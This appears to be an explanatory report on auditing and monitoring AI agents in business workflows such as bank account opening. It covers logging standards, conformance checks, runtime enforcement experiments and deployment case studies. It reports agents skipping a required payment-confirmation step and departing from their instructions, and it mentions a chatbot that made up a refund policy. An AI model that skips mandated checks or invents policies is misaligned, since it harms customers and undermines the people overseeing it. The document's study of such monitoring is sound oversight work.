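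The LEDGER demonstration covers two sessions. In the first, an agent analysed hourly air-quality measurements. Its first script failed because a software component was missing, and the graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the finished plot. In the second, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library. The first version passed its tests, but the agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and tested again. The finished code shows a single function and the agent's final message reports one passing test run, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour. A bank reviewer could use the same kind of detail to see whether a search covered both owners or only the first.

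Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether LEDGER makes audits better. They don't report a test with independent reviewers, the share of errors found, review times or a comparison with an ordinary log. They also don't report a false final claim in either session, so the examples can't show whether a reviewer would catch one. They leave it to future work to test whether the system would build the same graph twice from the same session. Until someone runs these tests, a "supports" link is best treated as a suggestion about where to look.

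### The OpenTelemetry format

A bank that buys agents from several suppliers will want their records in one format. OpenTelemetry is developing conventions for this. They represent a run as nested, timed entries called spans: one for the agent's whole task and, inside it, one for each call to the model and each use of a tool. Set against what an auditor needs, the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and the project's general guidance provide the following:

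| Needed for the audit | Provided by the conventions |
|---|---|
| Which tool the agent used, and when | Yes |
| Model requested and model that answered | Yes, as separate fields |
| Version of the agent | Yes, when available |
| Data source | An identifier, where applicable |
| Prompts, tool inputs and tool results | Only if the operator turns this on |
| Procedure version, permissions, human approvals | No dedicated fields for agents |

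The separate model fields are useful because a supplier can answer a request with a different model version from the one the bank requested. The bank could also raise the agent's version number whenever it changes the procedure.

The default settings are a bigger problem for an auditor. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, they leave out prompts and tool inputs, which can contain sensitive data, and keep only details such as model names and durations. The bank still wouldn't know whom the agent had screened in case 2041.

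The conventions are also unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that, as of 21 August, they were still marked as in development and had no official release there. A bank that adopts them now should expect field names to change and should record which version of the conventions each log uses.

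### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, imposes logging duties on systems it classes as high-risk. As of December 2026 these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before the original August 2026 deadline for many systems. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness;
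- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

The duties will generally cover a system already in use before the date they start to apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The logging article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to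 a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't name tool inputs, procedure versions or approvals, so two companies could both keep logs but have very different amounts of evidence.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use a high-risk AI system to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI Act sets the same minimum for the system's provider, though providers that are financial institutions keep these logs with their financial-services compliance documentation. Six months would be too short for a bank that may learn years later that a customer was laundering money.

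These duties may not cover the bank's agent, because opening a company's account is a different task from scoring an individual's creditworthiness. Anti-money-laundering law would still require the bank to document its customer checks.

### What a full log leaves out

The bank could record every tool call, input and result and still miss:

- phone calls, such as one in which the importer explains to a manager why the ownership chart is out of date;
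- chats, such as a message from a sales colleague asking the reviewer to hurry the application along;
- work in other systems, such as a specialist's private spreadsheet of suspicious addresses;
- cases that nobody entered, such as a company that branch staff turned away before it had an application number.

Cases that staff never enter also distort the bank's statistics. If branch staff turn away 50 companies and enter 100, of which the agent approves 90, the approval rate in the log is 90%, although only 60% of the companies that approached the bank got an account.

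An agent can make some of this easier to record. If it emails the importer through a tool, the software can store the message automatically, while a clerk's phone call is recorded only if the clerk writes a note. But people still talk to each other without going through the agent, and the bank has to look outside the log for those conversations.

### How much to keep

Recording more increases the risk of leaking personal information. A complete record of case 2041 contains the owners' dates of birth, copies of their identity documents and perhaps an alarming match with an innocent person of the same name. Every copy in a log is another place from which this information can leak. The bank can limit the risk by storing each document once, under restricted access, and logging only a reference to it. The reference is useful only while the document exists, so the bank has to keep both for the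 same period.

Somebody also has to read the records. If each run produces 40 events, a thousand applications produce 40,000, and an auditor who spends one minute on each event will need about 667 hours. Wang and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the risk, and recording the sources of individual tool inputs for actions that could do serious harm. The bank would then record full detail on the owners, the sanctions search and the final decision, and less on routine steps such as collecting the files. The bank could also keep everything for a random sample of runs, which would give auditors some chance of noticing a problem in a step it had considered harmless.

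## Checking the record against the procedure

When a thousand applications produce 40,000 logged events, software can do most of the first reading. A conformance check lets an auditor concentrate on the runs that departed from the procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) reports that organizations still don't use the method widely, partly because they may have no formal model of their process to compare the log with. A bank that has written down the six steps for its agent already has most of what it needs for the check.

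### Aligning a trace with the procedure

The leading technique, according to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026), is alignment. The software searches for the permitted sequence of steps that is closest to the trace and pairs the two up. If the agent skipped the sanctions search in step D, the result is:

| Trace | A | B | C | – | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A | B | C | D | E | F |

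A gap in the upper row is a step that the agent skipped. A gap in the lower row would be an extra step that the procedure didn't call for. In the simplest version each gap costs 1 and each match costs nothing, so this alignment costs 1. Fitness puts that cost in proportion:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost of the worst case)

In the worst case nothing matches, so all five recorded steps count as extra and all six prescribed steps count as skipped. That makes 11 deviations, and the fitness is 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91.

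An agent that skips only document collection also gets 0.91. Some other runs score below 0.91. The last column shows the fitness if the penalty is 10 for skipping step D and still 1 for any other gap.

| What the agent did | Trace | Cost | Worst case | Fitness | Weighted fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the sanctions search | A B C E F | 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Skipped collecting documents | B C D E F | 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
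| Went back for more documents | A B C A C D E F | 2 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Searched the sanctions lists after approving | A B C E F D | 2 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Without weights, the careful agent that went back for more documents scores lower than the one that never screened anybody. Screening late also scores lower than not screening, because the software counts the misplaced step twice, as missing and as extra. An auditor who started with the lowest scores would read the wrong runs first. Weighting corrects this, but someone has to choose the weights.

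Auditors seem to think in these terms. Laghmouch, Lizin and colleagues (2024), in *Auditors' Risk Perception of Process Control Deficiencies*, had 58 auditors judge deficiencies in purchasing and sales processes. The affected control accounted for 75% of the perceived risk, and the auditors considered missing steps among the riskiest deficiencies. The study measured what auditors believe, not what the deficiencies cost, but it is a reasonable basis for a first set of weights. The bank should set the weights before it looks at the agent's runs, so that it can't choose ones that make the agent look good.

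Averages hide individual failures even when the weights are sensible. If ten runs in a thousand skip the sanctions search and the rest are perfect, the average unweighted fitness is 0.999. The bank would learn more from being told that ten companies got accounts without a search.

### A procedure that nothing can violate

A lax procedure makes high fitness easy to achieve. Suppose the bank's instructions allowed the agent to carry out the six steps in any order and any number of times. Every trace would have a fitness of 1, including one in which the agent approved the company and did nothing else.

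Precision exposes this. It measures how much of what the procedure allows actually occurs in the log. One way to calculate it is to go through the recorded runs and count, at each point, how many different next steps the procedure allows and how many of those the agent ever took there:

precision = (next steps taken) / (next steps allowed)

Suppose the agent always works from A to F in order. The strict procedure permits only the step the agent takes at each of the six points, so precision is 6/6 = 1. The procedure that allows anything permits six steps at each point, so precision is 6/36, or about 0.17. A frame that only requires the agent to collect documents first, decide last and identify owners before screening them permits 1, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 next steps along the same route. Its precision is 6/10, or 0.6.

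Low precision isn't a fault in itself, because the bank may want the agent to have freedom that it hasn't needed yet. But the auditor can learn little from a clean result when precision is low. Precision can also rise because the agent has become less predictable. If the agent started using all 12 orders that the frame permits, precision would rise to 1 without any change to the procedure.

### No approval before screening

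Many of the rules in a frame concern time, such as "no approval before screening". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, this becomes

¬approve **W** screen

where ¬ means "not" and **W** means "weak until". The agent must not approve until it has screened. The rule also holds if the agent never screens anyone, provided that it never approves either, which is what the bank wants when the agent refuses an application at step A.

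*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing rules like this about an agent's tool calls. Its ready-made condition Before(screen, approve) looks like the same rule but is false if either call never happens, so a bank that used it alone would flag every application the agent refused. The correct version is "the agent never approved, or Before(screen, approve)".

This still doesn't ensure that the agent screened everybody. The language can also express a rule that the agent called the sanctions search with the name of every owner on the list. But a rule about every item on a list is automatically true when the list is empty, so an agent that found no owners would pass without a single search. Elkoussy and Perez had this problem in a test with questions about software code. Their rule required every name or file path in an answer to appear in a tool result. A stricter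 prompt raised the pass rate, but for the larger models the improvement came mostly from refusals, which contained no names or paths to check.

To score a run, AgentLTL gives each rule a weight:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

The software can also apply rules during the run. Before each tool call, it adds the proposed call to the trace and tests whether this would break a rule in a way that no later step could fix. An approval without a prior screening would break a rule this way, so the software can block it. The software can check a rule that a human must eventually review every possible match only at the end of the run, because until then the review might still happen.

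### What enforcement did to seven models

Elkoussy and Perez tried this on 12 kinds of synthetic procedure with loops, branches and lists to process. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a", so an agent couldn't guess a step's purpose from its name. Each of seven models did 360 runs in each of three settings:

- with no enforcement, the software only scored the finished trace;
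- with block-and-warn, it stopped a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged;
- with soft-block, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Correct answers, no enforcement | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
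| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five models and lowered it slightly for the two that had started highest. Part of the gain is automatic because the same rules block calls and score compliance. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models (four in the article's text, but three in its table), apparently because an agent can't recover once the software ends its run.

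Every model was weakest at keeping the steps in order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the whole sequence of calls. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that many of these violations came from agents that sent several calls at once or skipped some. Sending two independent calls together may be harmless, so a bank couldn't tell from the score alone whether its agent had skipped a call or just sent some together.

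They also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, with compliance making up half of the reward. On the full benchmark, its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its correct answers from 13% to 57%. It also improved on kinds of procedure that weren't in its training. The reward also included correct answers and closeness to a model trace, so compliance alone doesn't account for the gains. An auditor would want to test a model trained this way on rules that weren't used in its training.

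Someone still has to write the rules, and Elkoussy and Perez didn't study how often experts get them wrong. They generated their benchmark's rules automatically from a known correct run, which a bank can't do.

Rules about tool names and order also don't cover what the agent tells the customer. Cao and colleagues therefore compare what the agent reported with the data it had read, what it said about policy and what it did with the policy itself, and what it claimed to have done with its tool calls. Some of these comparisons require judgement, so Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to make them, although it was also one of the three models they evaluated.

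### The skipped payment confirmation

In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) applied a conformance measure to HMASP, an experimental payment system in which several agents pass a task between them. They tested 18 models on 1,000 requests, split equally among registering a card, retrieving card details, making a payment and rejecting irrelevant messages. Each model handled every request five times, for a total of 90,000 runs, with 1,250 payment runs per model.

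Two existing measures gave the system good marks. One was the share of tasks completed correctly. The other compared the handoffs between agents with the expected ones but ignored their order. Huang and colleagues added a third, the Agentic Success Rate (ASR), which breaks a run into transitions, meaning pairs of consecutive agents. If *E* is the collection of expected transitions and *O* the collection observed, counting repeats, then

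TR = |*E* ∩ *O*| / |*E*|

TP = |*E* ∩ *O*| / |*O*|

ASR = 2 × TR × TP / (TR + TP)

TR, or transition recall, falls when the agents skip handoffs. TP, or transition precision, falls when they add unnecessary ones. (This is a different quantity from the precision of a procedure.)

A payment should involve 11 agent visits and therefore 10 transitions. On the way, control returns to one of the agents so that the customer can explicitly confirm the payment. When a customer wrote something direct, such as "Process my payment", some models took this as confirmation enough and left out the detour. Those runs had nine visits and eight transitions, all of them expected ones. So TR is 8/10, TP is 8/8, and

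ASR = 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 88.9%

Ten of the 18 models skipped the confirmation at least once, and the other eight, including GPT-5.2, never did. Four of the ten had perfect scores on both older measures for payments, so nobody using those measures would have noticed the skipped confirmations. The remaining six of the ten also failed some payments.

Huang and colleagues write that the ten models "systematically" skip the checkpoint. They don't report how often, but for the four models with otherwise perfect scores, the averages contain the answer. Every deviation took the same shortcut, so each affected run lost 11.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1 averaged 99.96% on payments, a loss of 0.04 points, and

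0.04 / 11.1 × 1,250 ≈ 4.5

which means that it skipped the confirmation in four or five of its 1,250 payment runs. The same calculation gives three runs each for Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B, and one for Qwen2.5 32B. That is about a dozen skips in 5,000 runs. For the other six models, failed payments also pull down the average, so it doesn't reveal the number of skips.

"Systematically" therefore fairly describes the form of the error, since the models all took the same shortcut and the same kind of wording seems to have triggered it. But the word is misleading about frequency, because GPT-4.1 asked for confirmation in more than 99.6% of its payment runs.

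A rare error can still matter to a company that handles millions of payments, and it is hard to find by reading samples. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, give the condition for being 95% sure of seeing a kind of behaviour at least once in *n* runs:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05

where *p* is the share of runs in which it occurs. For something that happens in 1% of runs, an auditor needs to look at 299. For GPT-4.1's skipped confirmation, the number is about 830, and an auditor who read 100 payment runs would have a 70% chance of finding none. Software that checks every run has no such difficulty, provided that somebody has told it to look for the confirmation.

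The ASR itself can miss steps done in the wrong order. Suppose a supervising agent hands out each task and gets control back afterwards. The run supervisor → confirmation → supervisor → payment → supervisor contains the same transitions as supervisor → payment → supervisor → confirmation → supervisor. Both would score 100%, although in the second run the customer confirms a payment that has already gone through. A simple rule such as "no payment before confirmation" would catch this.

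Huang and colleagues used what they learned from the ASR to improve the prompts and add fixed routing rules. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, with its average share of completed tasks rising 67.9 percentage points from the original system. These changes fixed much larger problems than the missing confirmation, which remained in the final results. The researchers leave enforcing that step in the system's design to future work.

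### Learning the usual pattern from the runs

A conformance check needs a procedure to compare with, but an auditor can also draw a process map of what the agents did and look for surprises. Fournier and colleagues ran a toy system of three agents 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The map showed that the manager agent, which was supposed to delegate the arithmetic, did some of it itself in most runs. In some runs, another agent called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the sum had none.

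The researchers then gave a language model the written instructions and asked whether any of them explained a particular branch on the map. If none did, the variation was probably unintended and the instructions needed to be more precise. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools didn't fully stop it from using tools, so the researchers had to reword its instructions too. This is a very small example, but the method would suit a bank that had given its agent a loose procedure and wanted to know how the agent had interpreted it.

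In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used such maps to predict failure. They built an automaton from each of 12 public collections of agent runs, including software repair, web browsing and customer service. Each automaton is similar to the process map drawn from the bank clerks' ten runs. It has one state for each activity and one for the start, and it leaves out most transitions that occur only once. The automata had between 7 and 43 states.

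How well a run fitted the automaton did not predict whether it would fail. Cho and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Fitness scored about 0.50, which is chance level. This isn't surprising, because they built the automata from both failed and successful runs.

Details of how the agent moved through the automaton did much better. They included how often it visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how unusual its next steps were. Surprise measures how unusual a step is and equals −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the step given the one before. In the clerks' ten runs, D followed C ten times and A followed C three times, so going on to D has a surprise of about 0.4 and going back to A about 2.1. Together, these details reached an AUROC of 0.94 on telephone-company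 support tasks and 0.80 on software repair.

Cho and colleagues also built an early-warning monitor for software repair, which raised an alarm after an average of 32% of the run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. A high failure rate doesn't inflate AUROC. On that measure, the monitor's features scored 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run, which is better than chance but too weak to justify stopping an agent automatically.

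On three sets of customer-service tasks, a single automaton built from four models' runs fitted every model perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of steps more than the model does. Failures varied more between models, and predictors trained on one model's runs were less accurate on another's (0.79 against 0.88). A bank that changed models might see the same process map and still need a new failure predictor. To build one, it would need to know which past runs had failed, which banks often don't know.

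An automaton learned from an agent's runs can only show what is normal for that agent. If the agent had never screened anybody, the automaton would have no state for screening, and every run would fit it.

### Error, harmless variation or useful adaptation

A list of deviations isn't a list of faults. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a system that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then to check runs against them. In one of their examples, a customer of an airline had seven reservations and asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right ones and got full marks from the benchmark. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100 for several departures:

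- it made remarks such as that the itinerary "now makes more sense", when its instructions forbade subjective comments;
- it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which they also forbade;
- it didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

The remark about the itinerary is harmless. The missing confirmation could matter, because a cancellation can fail without an error message. But the confirmation was part of a plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task, so omitting it may not have broken any of the airline's rules.

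Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, offer a more systematic way to sort such findings. An analyst asks five questions in order and stops as soon as one settles the matter. Is the log wrong? Is the written procedure wrong or out of date? Did the case have a good reason to be different? If none of these explains the deviation, does it help or harm the process? And would a response be worth its cost? For the bank, the results might look like this:

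| What the check flags | What the analyst finds | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step D missing | The sanctions tool's own log contains both searches | False alarm (log) | Filter out; repair the logging |
| Steps A and C repeated | The procedure should have allowed a second request for documents | False alarm (procedure) | Filter out; correct the procedure |
| Step B missing | The register was offline, so the agent used a certified extract | Exception | Filter out |
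| Step D repeated | The second search cost almost nothing and changed nothing | Neutral | Ignore |
| An extra search on the company's address | It revealed three hundred other companies there | Positive | Adopt |
| Step D missing | Nobody searched for the owners | Negative | Prevent |

The first and last rows have the same flag, a missing step D. The analyst can't tell the two cases apart from the alignment alone and has to look at the sanctions tool's records.

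Grohs and colleagues recommend judging genuine deviations in groups of similar runs, because a single run may have turned out well by luck. They leave intent out of the judgment, since people who mean well may not foresee the consequences of their actions. This suits agents, whose stated reasons are weak evidence of intent. The hardest question is whether a deviation helped or harmed. An agent that saves the importer two days by breaking an internal rule has done both, and the framework doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

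Eight experienced analysts tried the framework on invented cases and found it complete and easy to follow. The researchers didn't test whether the analysts reached correct answers, so the trial is evidence that people can use the framework but not that it makes their judgements more accurate.

### Checking during the run or afterwards

This sorting takes time and often needs facts from outside the log, so it belongs in an audit after the run. A live check has only moments to allow or block a tool call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) concludes that fixed live checks help only when software can tell from the current state whether the policy allows the call, the tool would otherwise accept a forbidden call, and the work includes situations in which the agent would break the rule.

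The rule "No approval before screening" meets the conditions if the bank's account system would open an account for an unscreened company and the agent sometimes tries to open one. A live check is especially valuable in that case because the agent would otherwise get no error message and continue. If the account system already refuses such requests, a second check adds little. No fixed rule can decide whether an ownership chart looks suspicious.

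The kind of block matters as well. In AgentLTL's block-and-warn setting, an agent could open the account by sending the same request twice. Elkoussy and Perez found that agents rarely did this, but a sanctions rule needs a stronger guarantee. AgentLTL also defines a hard stop, which halts the run at the first violation, but the published experiments don't test it.

Stopping a run can itself cause damage. If the software halts the agent after it has opened an account but before it has set up transaction monitoring, nobody is watching the new customer. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the right response might be to undo earlier steps or call a person instead. The coded check before step F avoids much of this problem because there is nothing to undo at that point.

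## Handling exceptions and human review in companies that use agents

A coded check can stop the agent from approving a company it hasn't screened, but somebody still has to decide the application. Somebody also has to decide exceptions, which are cases for which the procedure gives no adequate instruction. Suppose the furniture importer belongs to a family trust, and the register doesn't list the trustees. Step C requires the agent to identify the owners, but it can't. Step F allows it to escalate to a human specialist, but the procedure doesn't specify which specialist, what that person will see, or what happens to the information they find.

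Vu and colleagues interviewed a process manager who wanted companies to give agents the same framework as employees, and who asked, "what would the employee do if they encounter difficulties?" A clerk who came across the trust might ask the colleague at the next desk or phone the importer. If the bank gives the work to an agent, it has to provide some substitute.

### Designing the hand-off

The simplest trigger for human review is a rule, such as sending every company owned by a trust to a specialist. An auditor can easily check whether the agent followed it. But a rule covers only the exceptions that somebody foresaw. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that use a second model to look for the others. It scores its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest.

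Specialists also read a random sample of the remaining files because the second model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Suppose the agent decides 1,000 applications a month and gets 40 wrong. The second model sends 100 files to specialists, including 25 of the wrong ones, which leaves 15 wrong decisions among the other 900. If the specialists sample 5% of those, they read 45 files and have a little over an even chance of finding at least one of the 15. Over a year they would find about nine of 180. That is enough to estimate roughly how often the agent makes errors that the second model misses, but most of those errors would remain uncorrected.

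Most of Vu and colleagues' interviewees were willing to let an agent handle low-risk tasks alone, but wanted a person involved in critical decisions, system changes and communication with outsiders. Applied literally, this would require a person to approve every email in which the agent asks the importer for a missing document. Reviewers with that many routine requests will soon approve them without checking, so the bank would do better to list the kinds of email that need approval.

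The interviewees named key users and the application's owner as the people to contact when an agent fails, and some suggested a dedicated team. At the bank, the importer's file should go to the specialist on trusts, because the software's owner may know nothing about them. The report that the agent got stuck should go to the owner, who may be able to fix the agent, which the specialist can't do. Interviewees also saw responsibility for failures as shared among the organization, its business leaders and the developers. That may be fair, but an auditor needs the name of the person who had to decide the importer's case.

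For complex decisions, the interviewees wanted to see how the agent had reached its conclusion, which data it had used and what the consequences might be. The clerks at KAS Bank got much less from their robots' exception reports. But a reviewer who reads the agent's conclusion first may be inclined to accept it. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a whitepaper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, discusses this problem in social surveys run with an AI interviewer. It recommends that researchers draft the first protocols and coding themselves, because people tend to stay close to an AI's version once they have seen it. The bank could show the specialist the ownership documents and ask who the owners are before revealing the agent's answer. This takes longer, so it probably makes sense only for risky companies.

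Finally, the bank has to decide whether to record what the specialist did. Suppose she phones the importer, gets the trust deed by email, screens two trustees and approves the account. If the log contains only "F: approved by specialist", it looks like a routine approval, and the agent will get stuck on the next trust as well. A useful record would contain at least this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
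| Reason for the hand-off | Register lists no trustees |
| Agent's proposal | One owner, the trust itself |
| Specialist's change | Added two trustees and screened both |
| Source | Phone call; trust deed received by email |
| Time spent | 35 minutes |
| Suggested change to the procedure | Ask for the deed in step A if a trust owns the company |

In the last row, one person's repair becomes a written instruction. Companies seem to do this in practice. Half of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey had prompts under 500 tokens, but 12% had prompts over 10,000. In interviews, developers described long prompts that had grown as teams added guardrails, policies and instructions for exceptions. Each addition makes the written procedure more complete, but it can conflict with an older one.

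### What companies were doing in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* is one of the few studies in which researchers asked the people who build agents how they supervise them. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Six of the interviewed teams were also still running pilots.

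The study's three best-known figures come from different groups, because respondents could skip questions:

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The team uses human evaluation | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 15 of the 20 interviewed teams |

The 74% is the share of systems that used human evaluation at all, since respondents could choose several methods, although the abstract describes these systems as ones that "depend primarily on human evaluation". About half used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. With only 31 answers, the margin of error on the 74% would be about 15 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample.

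Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used structured workflows, which would put them towards the tighter end of the options for binding an agent to a procedure. One team's agent helped clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed the medical need, and then identified risks, but it could decide how to carry out each step. Another agent suggested repairs to computer systems, and engineers carried them out. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated test environment.

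Teams relied on people partly because they had no quick way to tell whether the agent was right. Software developers can test an agent's code within minutes, but the team with the insurance agent learned of errors only later, from financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. The bank has much the same problem. Only 39% of the survey's respondents had compared their agent with the software or people that did the work before. The others may have had good reasons not to, since the old process often combined the two, but they can't tell whether the agent makes more mistakes than the clerks did.

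The respondents don't represent companies in general. Pan and colleagues recruited them through AI events, an online Berkeley course, social media and professional contacts. The interviews started with the researchers' own network and spread from there, mostly in the Americas. The study concentrated on agents that had reached real users, so an agent that a company abandoned because its reviewers couldn't keep up is unlikely to be in the data. Pan and colleagues describe their results as qualitative evidence, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

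The data are also a year old, and the models the teams were using, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, are out of date. The ten-step figure is probably the most outdated finding. Teams limited the number of steps partly because the agents' planning was unpredictable, and better models may have led them to relax the limit. The need for human evaluation is likely to last longer, because a better model doesn't make an insurer decide any sooner.

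Wu and colleagues cite newer figures from official labour-market research in Singapore, in which 28.5% of firms had adopted AI. Of the adopters, 70.7% reported higher productivity, and firms more often reported redesigned roles (18.9%) than a smaller workforce (6.2%). The figures cover AI of every kind, not just agents, and Wu and colleagues note that they omit the full cost of checking the AI's work, handling exceptions and repairing mistakes.

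### Where the rest of the work goes

When an agent takes the standard cases, people keep the difficult ones. Suppose the bank gets 100 applications a day. Eighty are standard and take a clerk 20 minutes each, and 20 are difficult and take an hour each, so the clerks need 2,800 minutes. If the agent takes the 80 standard ones, the remaining 20 still take 1,200 minutes, or 43% of the original time. If a clerk also spends three minutes checking each of the agent's files, the total is 1,440 minutes, just over half the original time. The agent still saves a lot of time, but a manager who counted only applications and cut staff by 80% would have less than half the people needed.

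Some work also moves to people whose time the bank doesn't count. If the agent keeps asking the importer for a shareholder list that a trust doesn't have, the importer has to phone and explain. If the agent no longer questions an address that three hundred companies share, the fraud team may have to deal with the results a year later. The account-opening department's figures look good in both cases. Wu and colleagues list this as a failure mode, in which productivity rises only because work has moved elsewhere.

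Sometimes customers catch an agent's errors. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes an Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told the customer, but it had to pay back $880. The error came to light because the customer pursued it, which most customers might not do for a smaller sum.

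AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to write down how experts handle exceptions, and when they escalate them, before building an agent. AWS's *Build agents to mirror your organizational skills and competencies* recommends starting with work that several experts do in the same way, and warns that if the documents capture the wrong variant, every run will repeat the error. The advice is sensible, though AWS also sells the tools for following it. But experts agree most easily on standard cases and are likely to differ on exceptions, so a company that automates only what they all agree on still has to decide who will handle the rest.

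### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where appropriate. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles, but it withdrew the cuts in August.

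Commonwealth Bank insisted that its bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week but then had to concede that calls had risen, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which draws on the Australian Financial Review. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, had been saying for weeks that calls were rising. Its *WIN* reports that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

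Both claims about the calls could be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have answered, but total calls rose by 5,000 a week, staff would still have had 3,000 more to answer than before. The claimed reduction was also small. Microsoft, which has worked with the bank on a customer service system since 2024, says the contact centre handles 50,000 phone calls a day. If it was about as busy in 2025, 2,000 calls a week was less than 1% of the total, and normal weekly variation could easily have hidden a change of that size or been mistaken for one.

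A count of calls doesn't show how long they take, how difficult they are or who answers them. The costs of the new arrangement included overtime and team leaders' hours, which a figure for calls avoided wouldn't have captured. The bank told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologized to the staff. According to the union, management also admitted it hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

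The public record doesn't explain why calls rose. The union says it took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal because the bank refused to be open about call volumes. No published figures show how often the bot sent callers to the wrong specialist, or how many callers hung up or rang back. The case is therefore good evidence that managers can misjudge staffing needs when they look at one number, but poor evidence that the bot did badly or that callers were bringing back tacit work it couldn't do. The cuts also affected fewer than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff.

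### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). It said the average conversation took two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the chatbot to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024.

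In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always talk to a human. Ivanova reports that he told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". According to CX Dive, Klarna told investors the same month that its customer service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years and that customer satisfaction had remained steady.

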